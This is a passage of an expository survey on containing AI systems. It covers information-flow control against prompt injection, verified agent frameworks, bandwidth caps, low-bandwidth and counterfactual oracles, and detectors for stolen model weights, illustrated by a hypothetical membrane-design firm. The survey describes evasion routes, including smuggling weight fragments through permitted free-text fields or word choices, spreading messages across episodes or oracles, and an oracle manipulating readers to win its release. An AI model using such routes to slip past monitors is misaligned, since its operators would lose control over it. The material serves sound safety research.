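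*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's system, FIDES, and measures its drawbacks in more detail. Each piece of data in FIDES has a confidentiality label, which can list the people who may read it, and an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted. Anything the agent derives from several pieces of data carries the restrictions of all of them. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document, and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, then only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

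FIDES checks two policies before the agent uses a tool. The first permits an action with real consequences only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data. The second permits a message to be sent only to people who are allowed to read everything in it. Costa and colleagues note that enforcing only the first policy gives a form of robust declassification. Confidential data can then leave, but only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to release it, so the release is presumably intentional.

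On their own, these policies would severely limit an agent, because once it reads a single untrusted email, everything it decides afterwards is untrusted too. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables. The planner, which chooses the next action, receives only a placeholder for the body of an email and can pass the placeholder to another tool without reading the contents. If the planner needs information from the contents, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. For example, it might ask whether any of three emails requests a meeting and accept only yes or no. A policy can let the agent act on such an answer, since an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one word.

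Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as "too restrictive". Under it, an agent that had used any tool that might read confidential data could no longer use any tool that might have a public effect. Their system, FIDES, enforces a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which blocks direct copying of secrets but does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose an agent reads a confidential note about a merger and then, only if the merger is going ahead, uses a tool that loads a public stock-market page and takes no input. The request carries no confidential data for the policy to block, but anyone who sees it arrive and knows the agent's task can infer that the merger is going ahead. The guarantee also does not cover leaks through timing or the length of network packets.

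In the AgentDojo tests, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without policy checks. With FIDES's checks switched off, 21 succeeded, about as many as with the best defence that relied on a model's judgement. With the checks on, the benchmark still counted three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues reviewed these by hand and concluded that none was real.

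Two choices affect how much that zero means. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so FIDES knew in advance where attacks could come from. An ordinary company would have to guess. They also set aside attacks that altered the text the agent passed on but did not redirect its actions or leak anything confidential. That is sensible if the aim is to stop hijacking, but for the membrane firm, text secretly altered on its way to the workshop could be the worst outcome.

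The checks also made the agent considerably less useful, even when nobody was attacking it. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed without attacks.

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

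Averaged over the four groups, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50%. So the variables recovered some of the loss, but FIDES still completed about 40% fewer tasks than the unprotected agent.

Part of this loss came from the model. GPT-4o confused variable names and used tools it didn't need. When Costa and colleagues replaced it with o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Both models date from 2024, so a current one would probably do better. But many tasks failed because the policy worked as intended. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a defence against hidden instructions has to prevent. A better model will not complete those tasks unless someone relaxes the policy.

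The membrane firm could use such labels to keep its patent notes inside the boundary. They would help less with a dangerous design, because CaMeL and FIDES are both designed for a trusted planner that reads untrusted text, whereas the firm distrusts the system that does the planning. If the firm labelled all of that system's output untrusted, the first of FIDES's policies would block every design the system submitted.

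### Proving that the boundary holds whatever the AI does

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, treat the model as completely untrusted. They note that training a model to behave well, reading its reasoning and testing it against attacks all depend on facts about the model that nobody can verify. They propose instead to verify the agent's framework, the ordinary software that receives the model's requests and carries them out. They compare this approach to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when active control fails, whatever the cause.

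The framework accepts only certain types of action. For the membrane firm there might be four: read a paper from the library, run a simulation, submit a design, or stop. The proof treats the AI as a procedure with no contents, which may return any action of these types, with any details, at any time. The proof has to work for every such action, so it covers a stupid model, a brilliant one, and one that is trying to get out.

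At each step, the framework is in some state s, receives an action a, produces an event e at the boundary, and moves to a new state s′. An event might be "a file leaves" or, after a refused request, "nothing happens". The policy is a condition P(s, a, e, s′) that every step must satisfy. One of the firm's conditions would be that a file may leave only if none has left since Monday.

Proving such things directly about real code is laborious, so Moon and Varshney use two descriptions of the framework. One is an abstract model that contains just enough detail to express the policy. The other describes how the code operates. For the firm's rule, the abstract model needs only a counter that stands at 0 or 1. The code might keep a dated log of released files. The proof has to show that the code refines the model, which involves three conditions:

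- R1: The code and the model start in matching states. The empty log matches a counter at 0.
- R2: For every step the code can take in response to an action, the model can take a step in response to the same action, with a matching event, and the two end in matching states again. If the system submits a second design on Wednesday, the code finds an entry in its log and refuses, and the model finds its counter at 1 and refuses too.
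- R3: Whenever the model's step obeys the model's policy, the matching step in the code obeys the code's version of the policy. If the model releases a file only when the counter is at 0, the code releases one only when the log is empty.

Suppose a programmer mistakenly writes code that clears the log every time a simulation ends. The system submits a design on Tuesday and then runs a simulation. The log is now empty, but the model's counter is still at 1, so the states no longer match and R2 fails. Moon and Varshney wrote their proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and the checker would reject the proof for this code. A tester would find the mistake only by trying those actions in that order.

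By the soundness theorem, if the abstract model obeys its policy under every possible sequence of actions, and the code refines the model, then the code obeys its own policy at every step, whatever the AI does. To prove this for any AI and any run of the code, we start with R1, which guarantees that the run begins in a state that matches the model's. Applying R2 to each step in turn builds a run of the model with the same actions. The model obeys its policy throughout this run because it does so under every sequence of actions. By R3, the code then obeys its own policy at each step.

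This theorem still holds for a more capable AI, because the proof covers every action the AI could choose. That is an advantage over a guarantee that depends on how the AI behaves. But the theorem describes events in a mathematical model. To apply it to a running system, Moon and Varshney have to assume that every effect the AI can have on the outside passes through the checked interface and appears in the proof as an event. They call this assumption effect exclusivity.

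If the system can open a network connection by some other route, the theorem doesn't cover what goes through it. It also doesn't cover flaws in the operating system, faulty hardware or signals sent through timing. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that became known in April 2026 after nearly a decade, as a reason not to assume the lower layers are secure. They recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox. The proof thus depends on the air gaps, data diodes and hypervisors around it, most of which have no comparable proof.

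Moon and Varshney tested the approach on PocketFlow, a deliberately tiny framework with four types of action. They proved that an agent could read files only inside its own workspace, use only the tools on a list, and take no more than a set number of steps. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. To their knowledge, nobody had previously verified an agent framework in this way. Commercial frameworks can have dozens of action types and much more complicated logic, so the test doesn't show how far the method scales.

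It also revealed a failure that Dafny could not detect. When an AI model writes both a rule and the proof that some code obeys it, the rule may only describe what the code already does. To guard against this, Moon and Varshney hid the code from the model while it wrote the rule, and for comparison they also ran the process with the code visible. One test program read documents from an approved list, but the template for the rules had an entry for tools and none for documents. With the code visible, the model left the tool entry empty. The rule "every tool the agent used is on the list" was then true because the record of tools was always empty, and nothing restricted which documents the agent read. The proof passed, as did all three automatic checks meant to catch worthless specifications.

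The membrane firm could make the same mistake without an AI model. The statement "The gatekeeper has approved every file in the release log" is true when the log is empty, and it stays true if the export program writes its records somewhere else. In 1982, Goguen and Meseguer divided the work into four stages: finding out what security an organisation needs, stating this formally, modelling the system, and proving that the model satisfies the statement. They observed that only the last stage is purely mathematical. Dafny can make that stage almost infallible, but it doesn't make the other three more reliable.

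### What the proof leaves out

Moon and Varshney restrict their guarantee to properties of actions, events and states. It does not cover truthfulness, non-deception or non-manipulation, because whether a sentence is true or manipulative depends on its meaning, and the framework treats the sentence only as a value of the permitted type. They acknowledge this limit and describe the method as a fail-safe for one class of harms.

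The exclusion matters more for a contained designer than for an office agent. An office agent can do harm by deleting a database or transferring money, and a framework can forbid those actions. The membrane firm wants its system to submit designs, and submitting a harmful design is the same type of action as submitting a useful one. A proof can establish that at most one file leaves each week and that the file is no larger than 1 megabyte, has the four permitted fields and has been approved by a gatekeeper. The file could meet all these conditions and still describe a membrane that slowly releases a toxic solvent into drinking water.

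Moon and Varshney list theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, among the dangers the method can prevent. The method can stop the system from sending the weights to an address that isn't on the permitted list. But if the field for manufacturing steps accepts free text, the system can put a small piece of the weights there every week, and the policy will let it through. Anthropic's Cowork had a similar weakness, because attackers could extract files through an address that its filter permitted.

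The obvious remedy is to narrow the interface, and Moon and Varshney argue that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow it is. A framework that lets an agent run arbitrary commands guarantees very little, even after careful verification. The firm could require the system to pick a polymer from a list of 200, give the thickness in whole nanometres and assemble the manufacturing steps from a menu of standard operations. The gatekeeper could then check every option on the list before the system used it, and the system would have no free text in which to make appeals.

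The firm bought the system to find a better membrane, and the best one may use a polymer that isn't on the list of permitted ingredients. The system can still combine listed ingredients in new ways, which may be enough for some products. For a truly new material, the firm has to accept a description that can't be specified in advance. The proof then covers only the format of the output, and someone else has to judge the content.

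### Undecidability and the right to refuse

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* seems to rule out any such guarantee. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues builds on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever.

Suppose a checker, Harm(R, D), could always determine in finite time whether running program R on input D would harm people. For any program T and input I, we could then build a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I in isolation, where T can't hurt anyone, and does something harmful only if T halts. HaltHarm would harm people if and only if T halts on I, so running the checker on HaltHarm would determine whether T halts. Turing proved that no method can determine this in every case, so the checker can't exist.

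Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to AI by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program, including ones like HaltHarm. They define containment as a control that lets a program run if and only if it does no harm. Such a control would need a checker that the result shows is impossible, so they conclude that nobody can compute a general solution to containment.

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risks, objects that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Likewise, engineers can establish that a specific program behaves well, and can write it to make this easier. CSER adds that designers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't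 run arbitrary programs. Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, but accepts that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses can be verified.

This is a reply to the popular reading of the paper, that safety research is futile, but it is less convincing about the systems people want to contain. Modern agents constantly write and run new programs, and an agent that couldn't do so would be of little use for designing membranes.

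A stronger reply is that the theorem depends on the "if and only if" in the definition, which requires a control to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. No control can do both, but a control that refuses everything does the first. A less extreme control could spend an hour looking for a proof that a program is harmless, allow the program if it found one, and refuse it otherwise. It would always answer within the hour, and if its rules of proof are sound, it would never allow a harmful program. Given HaltHarm, it would allow the cases where it could prove that T runs forever and refuse the rest.

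Because of undecidability, the control must refuse some harmless programs. If it refused none, it would be the perfect checker that cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues expect that the error rate can at best be reduced to a small positive number. A control with the right to refuse can err only by refusing harmless programs, so its mistakes lose the firm useful work but never let something harmful out. Many programming languages make a similar tradeoff, rejecting some correct programs in order to exclude certain kinds of faulty ones.

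Moon and Varshney's method avoids the difficulty in another way, because the firm has to make a decision only about the output file and never has to predict what the AI will do.

For that file, the firm's problem is defining "safe" rather than computability. A rule of refusing whatever it can't prove safe requires a formal definition, and nobody has one for a membrane that covers toxicity, ageing and whatever a plant operator may do with the sheet. Applied literally, the rule would make the firm refuse every membrane. The rule is easier to apply in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof completely, regardless of where it came from. The firm can still apply the rule to file size, the number of files and the permitted fields, where proof is possible, but it will need other evidence about the chemistry.

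## Limiting how much information goes in and comes out

The membrane firm may be unable to prove that a design is safe, but it can easily limit the size of the file, the number of files and what the system can read. A guard who knows no chemistry can enforce these limits. How much they help depends on how much information would have to cross the boundary to cause harm, which varies greatly from one danger to another.

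### Counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one item from a list of N conveys at most log₂ N bits. Choosing one of 1,024 membrane designs conveys at most 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The average can be lower. In the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948, an answer with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, and the average over all the answers is the entropy,

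H = −Σ p log₂ p.

If the system picks one design half the time and spreads its other choices evenly over the remaining 1,023, the entropy is about 6 bits.

The average amount a program leaks about a secret is a poor guide to risk when the program occasionally reveals the whole secret. Geoffrey Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) makes this point. Suppose the secret is a random 80-bit key. Program A publishes the whole key if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise publishes the number 1. Program B always publishes the last 11 bits. A leaks slightly less by Shannon's measure, about 10.2 bits against 11 for B, but it reveals the entire key one time in eight, while B always leaves 69 bits to guess.

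Smith proposed comparing the thief's best chance of guessing the secret in one try, before and after seeing the output:

leakage = log₂ (chance after ÷ chance before).

Program A raises the chance from 1 in 2⁸⁰ to about 1 in 8, a leak of 77 bits. Program B still leaks 11 bits. The choice of measure doesn't matter much for the membrane menu, which can leak at most 10 bits under either one.

The ceiling assumes that only the system's choice of answer varies. If the system can also choose which day of the week to submit it, an observer can distinguish 7 × 1,024 outcomes, which is 12.8 bits. The firm can remove the extra 2.8 bits by releasing every answer at noon on Friday. Letting the system refuse adds only a 1,025th outcome, but the firm may respond to a refusal by asking again, which gives the system another answer.

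### The low-bandwidth oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a low-bandwidth oracle, which has to choose its answer from a short list, L. The paper assumes, with deliberate pessimism, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would eventually get it released, and that it values release above any other reward. An oracle that could say anything would give that answer, but the low-bandwidth oracle can't because the operators have left it off the list. The paper also describes a "counterfactual" oracle, which answers as if nobody would read the answer.

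The operators can write the list by hand. If they want to allow general answers, they can instead estimate the length K of the shortest message that could do harm and permit only shorter ones. The paper leaves open how to estimate K. The membrane firm would do better with a written list, which could contain the 1,024 designs made by combining 8 polymers, 16 thicknesses and 8 pore sizes.

The operators reward the oracle according to what happens after it answers. If they can rank everything on the list by results, one possible reward is

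R = (|L| − r) ÷ (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of answers and r is the rank of the one the oracle chose. The best answer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The membrane firm can't make 1,024 sheets to find the ranking. For cases like this, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest trying the oracle's choice alongside another picked at random, and rewarding the oracle for the difference. The workshop would then make two sheets a week.

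The reward must also be episodic, so that the oracle optimizes only the reward for its current answer. An episode is a bounded period of operation, after which the operators settle the system's reward and reset its state. An oracle that also optimized for later episodes could spread a dangerous message over many harmless answers. For example, fifty weekly choices from the membrane menu total 500 bits, enough for about 60 characters of text.

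Splitting a question between two oracles can cause the same trouble. Suppose the operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can't score either half until they have both, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message and both can gain from the result. The remedy is to verify and reward one half before asking for the other. The membrane firm could ask for a polymer, test it at a standard thickness, and assign the reward before asking about thickness and pore size.

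The design depends on every listed answer being safe. Suppose one of the 1,024 membranes is dangerous and the firm has missed it. A system that chose at random would pick it about once in twenty years of weekly answers, but one that chose the most harmful answer would pick it in the first week. Spot checks work tolerably well against random faults but are nearly useless here, so the firm has to examine the whole list.

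The paper also uses "safe" narrowly, to mean that the answer won't lead to the oracle's release. A membrane that slowly leaks solvent into drinking water would count as safe under this definition. The reward would discourage the oracle from choosing that membrane only if the workshop detected the leak before the episode ended. If the leak began after five years, the oracle would already have received the full reward.

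### Using the system only a few times

If each use carries some risk, the operators can also cut the number of uses. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, gives the arithmetic. With a probability p of a fatal error at each use, the chance of getting through n uses without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1 in 10,000 and n = 1,000, this comes to about 90%. A self-driving car needs far greater reliability because it makes decisions continuously. If it decides once a second, one fatal error in a million hours is one wrong decision in 3.6 billion. People might want only a thousand answers from a very capable oracle, so Turchin thinks a combination of fairly fragile safeguards could be enough. With the same p, the membrane firm, which has about fifty files a year, would have a 99.5% chance of a year without disaster.

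The 1 in 10,000 figure is hard to establish by testing. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than that, the firm would need about 30,000 uses without a fatal error. If the risk were exactly 1 in 10,000, that many uses would have a 95% chance of including at least one fatal error.

The formula also treats the risk as constant and each use as independent. This is reasonable for a machine that makes random mistakes, but not for a system that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave, which is the "treacherous turn" of Turchin's title. With such a system, forty-nine good membranes would be very weak evidence about the fiftieth. Limiting the number of uses would still give it fewer opportunities, and that seems a better argument for the limit than the 90%.

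Turchin also suggests asking a powerful oracle once for the code of a narrower program, such as one that searches for life-extending drugs, and then using only that program. This reduces how often the oracle is used, but it replaces many small outputs with one large one that somebody has to check.

### Caps on outgoing data as a defence of model weights

Limits on volume work best against theft of the model itself. If the membrane system's weights take up 1 terabyte and 1 megabyte may leave each week, a thief who controlled every outgoing byte would need a million weeks, or about 19,000 years, to copy them out. A thief can compress the weights first, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) estimates that this cuts the time needed by multiple orders of magnitude. After a hundredfold cut, the theft would still take about 190 years.

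A company that sells access to its model has a harder problem, since it has to send out far more than a megabyte a week. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that a cap might be practical even for such a company. Its main example is a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 terabytes (10¹⁴ bytes) of weights. If this model wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of 8 billion people, it would produce 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. If each token could be sent in only 0.1 bits, the books would total 10¹³ bytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. The company could then cap its lifetime uploads below the size of the model and still deliver every book.

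The 0.1 bits would come from compression. The company keeps the strong model in an inner data centre and puts copies of a weaker model, whose loss it can accept, both there and in an outer one. The weaker model predicts each token of the reply, and the inner centre sends only what the outer centre needs to correct the predictions. Sending a token takes about 0.015 bits if the weaker model assigns it a 99% probability, and 10 bits if it assigns it a 1-in-1,024 probability.

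In a small experiment reported with the post, this method got below 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably. At 1 bit per token, the books take up as much data as the weights, so the cap no longer rules out theft. The post's author, who claims no expertise in security, gave the scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building and about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence. He also points out that a thief who controls the data centre could run the model there without moving it.

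Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They limit the rate at which data leaves the systems that hold model weights, and security software can block unusual traffic. This is less ambitious than a lifetime cap, because it aims to slow a thief down until somebody notices. The announcement gives no figure for the limit. In an accompanying report, Anthropic called the control experimental and said that weights might eventually have to go on air-gapped networks. The company also had to find out where its outgoing data was going before it could limit it, which it reported as a benefit largely unrelated to theft.

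### Checking ordinary replies for stolen weights

Whatever the cap on output, a thief who controls the server can try to hide pieces of the weights in replies to customers by choosing among words that would all read naturally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the replies against what the model should have written. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a random number then selects one. If the company records the seed that generates the random numbers, a separate trusted computer can repeat the calculation and should get the same token. Hiding a message means changing some of the tokens, and those changes show up as mismatches.

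Uncompromised servers also produce mismatches, because GPU rounding varies slightly from run to run. The detector estimates how likely it is that rounding alone would produce each token, and flags tokens that rounding is unlikely to explain. On a model with 30 billion parameters, this limited the data a thief could hide to under 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

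The estimate assumes that the checking computer works as intended, that nobody can alter the logs, that the thief can't predict which replies the company will check, and that no information leaks through timing. A thief who had broken into the whole data centre might make several of these assumptions false at once.

In October 2026, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reported a practical problem as well. When set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, the 2025 detector flagged nearly every honest stream of replies and missed the simpler of two simulated attacks altogether. The original work had not said how to combine evidence over time, so this rule was one interpretation, and a harsh one, but an operator has to choose some rule.

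Their replacement keeps a running score, which starts at 1. After each reply, the monitor multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ is a weight that the monitor sets before seeing the reply. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious reply multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. If honest replies are suspicious a tenth of the time, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then puts the chance that it ever reaches 200 at no more than 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Four suspicious replies in a row would take it from 1 to 915. The real monitor averages seven such scores, for mismatches of different severity, and allows another 1 in 200 for errors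 in estimating q.

In tests on four models, this monitor raised no false alarms. It caught every stream from a thief who didn't know the random seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. A patient thief who knew the seed did better, leaking about 0.03 bits per token on one model without being detected in any of the test's 250 replies. At that rate, leaking 1 terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, or 2.6 billion short books. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, the length of a long magazine article. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore claim that such limits can slow the theft of weights but not prevent the theft of small secrets.

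### Why the same cap does little for a design

A harmful design also takes few bits to describe. The table compares three weekly allowances, assuming that a recipe is one page of 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits uncompressed.

| Weekly allowance | 1 terabyte of weights | A one-page recipe | A 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte | 19,000 years | 333 fit in one file | 31,250 fit in one file |
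| 1 kilobyte | 19 million years | 3 weeks | 31 fit in one file |
| 10 bits | 15 billion years | 46 years | 26 weeks |

The firm's present limit protects the weights well but gives almost no protection to the people who will drink the water. Tightening it helps only up to a point, because a recipe for a bad membrane is about as long as a recipe for a good one, so any cap that blocks the bad recipe also blocks the good one. At 10 bits a week, the firm is back to choosing from a menu, where specifying a dangerous item takes no more bits than specifying a safe one.

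One way round this is to have a weaker model, which the firm has more reason to trust, write the design outside the boundary with a little help from the strong system inside. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested this kind of help in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). Haiku, a small Anthropic model, attempted problems in mathematics, science and programming. It then asked Opus, a larger model, ten yes-or-no questions about each attempt and used the answers to revise it. With this help, Haiku solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had first got wrong and Opus could solve, depending on the test.

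Haiku did about as well on the easier tests when it answered its own questions, so most of that improvement didn't come from the ten bits. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, it recovered 7.9% with Opus's answers and 6.5% with its own. Opus also had the correct solutions when it replied, which the membrane system would not have. Haiku recovered 13.1% on that exam when Opus wrote the questions as well, but the questions then also carry information out of the strong model, so the total is more than 10 bits.

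These were small, fixed problems with known answers, and Rinberg and colleagues did not test open-ended design. The arrangement would at least limit the strong system to choosing among designs that the weaker model can produce, but the firm could get a new membrane only if one is among them.

### Controlling what the system knows

The firm can also restrict what information the system receives. A system that has never learned English or heard of gatekeepers would struggle to persuade one to release it. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) proposes a way to build such a system by separating the ability to learn from knowledge of the world. MDL stands for minimum description length, roughly the length of the shortest complete description of something.

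He imagines a time when AI systems can build better AI systems and nobody understands how they work inside. The operators would have one of them build the smallest system that can be taught a wide range of subjects. Vocabulary takes up a lot of space and a teacher can supply it later, so the smallest learner would start without it, as infants do. It couldn't work out the missing words by reasoning alone, because logic doesn't determine which language the people outside speak.

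The operators would then teach separate copies of this learner a few selected subjects each and record everything they supply. Drexler calls this knowledge metering. After each task, they could restart a copy from a saved state so that it retains nothing. For engineering, he sketches a team of specialists. One discusses the user's needs and another turns them into a physical specification, while others generate designs, test them in simulation, or file the good ones in a catalogue. The specialist that designs the membrane would need to know polymer chemistry and fluid mechanics, but no human language.

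Drexler acknowledges weaknesses in the plan. A learner may infer things nobody taught it, and he says the extent of this can be "extraordinarily hard to judge". Specialists that are safe separately may not be safe when connected. The plan also assumes that the AI doing the distilling does so honestly. He answers that operators could, if necessary, go back to a version from before the problem arose, but this works only if they can tell when it arose.

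Today's language models are poorly suited to the first step. Drexler said in 2015 that machine learning already kept learning ability and knowledge apart, since a compact program learned from gigabytes of separate data. That is still true of the program before training, but an untrained language model can't design anything. It learns to pick up new tasks from a page of instructions by training on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and it absorbs facts about people, companies and computer security from the same text. Developers can delete documents on a sensitive subject before training, but other documents may mention or imply the same facts.

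Even the membrane firm's library would undermine the plan, because chemistry papers include names, dates, universities and funders, and are written in a human language. The firm could reduce the papers to tables of measurements, but this would remove the reasoning about why a polymer failed. The system could also learn from the firm's requests. For example, it could infer something about the market from a request for a membrane that beats a particular price.

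Controlling what the system retains is much easier. A language model's weights change only if somebody trains it further, so the firm can start each Monday with the same weights and an empty disk. The system can't learn from last week's failures, which is a real loss in engineering. Drexler's catalogue would restore some of that memory by carrying finished designs forward. It would also let each week's copy leave a message for the next, which weakens the reset that an episodic reward depends on. If the firm admits one entry a week from the menu of 1,024, the message can be no longer than 10 bits.

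## Question-answering systems designed to have no reason to influence the outside

Suppose the membrane firm's barrier has no leaks, and its system releases one file a week and starts each Monday with no memory. People still read the file and act on it. They may build a plant around the design, drop a rival project or give the system a bigger budget. If the system can predict these reactions, it can choose its answer partly to bring them about. The barrier can't prevent this, because the firm built it to let the answer through. Several researchers have therefore tried to design a system's reward or training so that it gains nothing from its answers' effects on the world.

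In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed how to control an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. An oracle might get itself released through blackmail, bribery, feigned benevolence, or useful answers whose side effects free it. They examined precautions such as isolating the machine, resetting it between questions and shaping its goals. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Isolation and resets restrain an oracle that already has a reason to get out, so they have to work every time. Changing its goals could remove that reason, but a way to do this still has to be worked out.

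### The counterfactual oracle

Besides the low-bandwidth oracle, with its short menu of answers, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* proposes the counterfactual oracle. It works like this:

1. The operators ask for a quantity, F, that they can measure later, such as the price of a polymer in three months.
2. The oracle writes down an answer, o, without knowing whether anyone will read it.
3. A random device decides whether to hide the answer.
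4. If the device hides it, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits three months, records the price, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.
5. If the device doesn't hide it, the operators end the episode with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where E is the event that the device hides the answer, and I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². If the price is equally likely to be 10 or 20, the answer 15 scores −25 either way, while the answer 10 scores 0 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −50.

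A manipulative answer can affect people only if they read it, and in that case the reward is already fixed at zero. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, so it does best by predicting what F will be if its prediction goes unread. Because it can't tell whether the answer will be read, it has to give the same good answer every time. The scheme doesn't limit the length of the answer, and operators can ask several questions at once by adding up the scores.

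The random device has to be unpredictable, because an oracle that knew people would read a given answer would earn zero for it whatever it wrote, and would have no reason to answer truthfully. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer. When the device hides an answer, they warn operators to go without it rather than put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

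The scheme produces very little training data. Only hidden answers yield a training signal, so if the device hides 1% of them, the membrane firm, at fifty questions a year, would get one signal every two years on average. Hiding half the answers would speed up learning, but the firm would lose half the forecasts it wanted. It could first train the oracle on old questions whose answers nobody needs to read, such as last year's prices. The oracle might then learn to distinguish practice questions from real ones, and the incentive depends on it not being able to.

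Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a counterfactual oracle using a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if the forecast was hidden, or 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast if it was public. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones, because it had learned to predict what companies would earn if its forecasts were hidden. A public forecast of 10.5 for the same company would have come true, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, but the counterfactual oracle has no incentive to give it.

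### Questions that fit the scheme badly

The scheme works well when a machine can measure the outcome and the forecast doesn't affect it. "How much water will pass through this sheet in the first hour?" is a good question, because the forecast doesn't change how salt water behaves. A request for a formal proof also works, since a program can check the proof without anyone reading it.

Counterfactual answers work badly for questions whose outcome depends on what the reader does. A company that asks whether its new product will sell, and then sets the price according to the answer, gets a forecast of what would happen if it had never received the answer. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that anyone reading a counterfactual answer already knows that its premise is false. The objection matters little if the answer has little effect on the outcome,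 but people usually pay for forecasts to change what they do.

Requests for designs fit badly for another reason. Somebody has to make a membrane before it can be scored, and to do that they need the file that nobody is supposed to read. The firm could install an automatic workshop that builds the membrane, tests it and destroys it without anyone seeing it. But the system's output would then act on physical equipment in exactly the cases that earn a reward. If a strange recipe could make the workshop's software falsely report a perfect result, the system would have a strong incentive to write it.

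The firm could instead supply a membrane design and ask the oracle how well it will work. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work gives useful answers only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. The firm would likewise have to make and test some membranes without seeing the forecasts, and it would still need another source of designs.

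It is also doubtful that a network trained this way would have the incentive in the formula. Training adjusts a network's weights so that answers like the ones that scored well become more likely. Only hidden answers produce an adjustment, so the network's behavior when people read its answers carries over from the hidden cases. A network with one layer of 128 artificial neurons just gives its usual forecast. A large language model, however, already has habits from earlier training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that models trained to imitate human text may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and that training on human approval makes this worse. The counterfactual reward gives such a model no new reason to manipulate its readers, but it may not remove any existing tendency to do so.

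### Boxed Myopic AI

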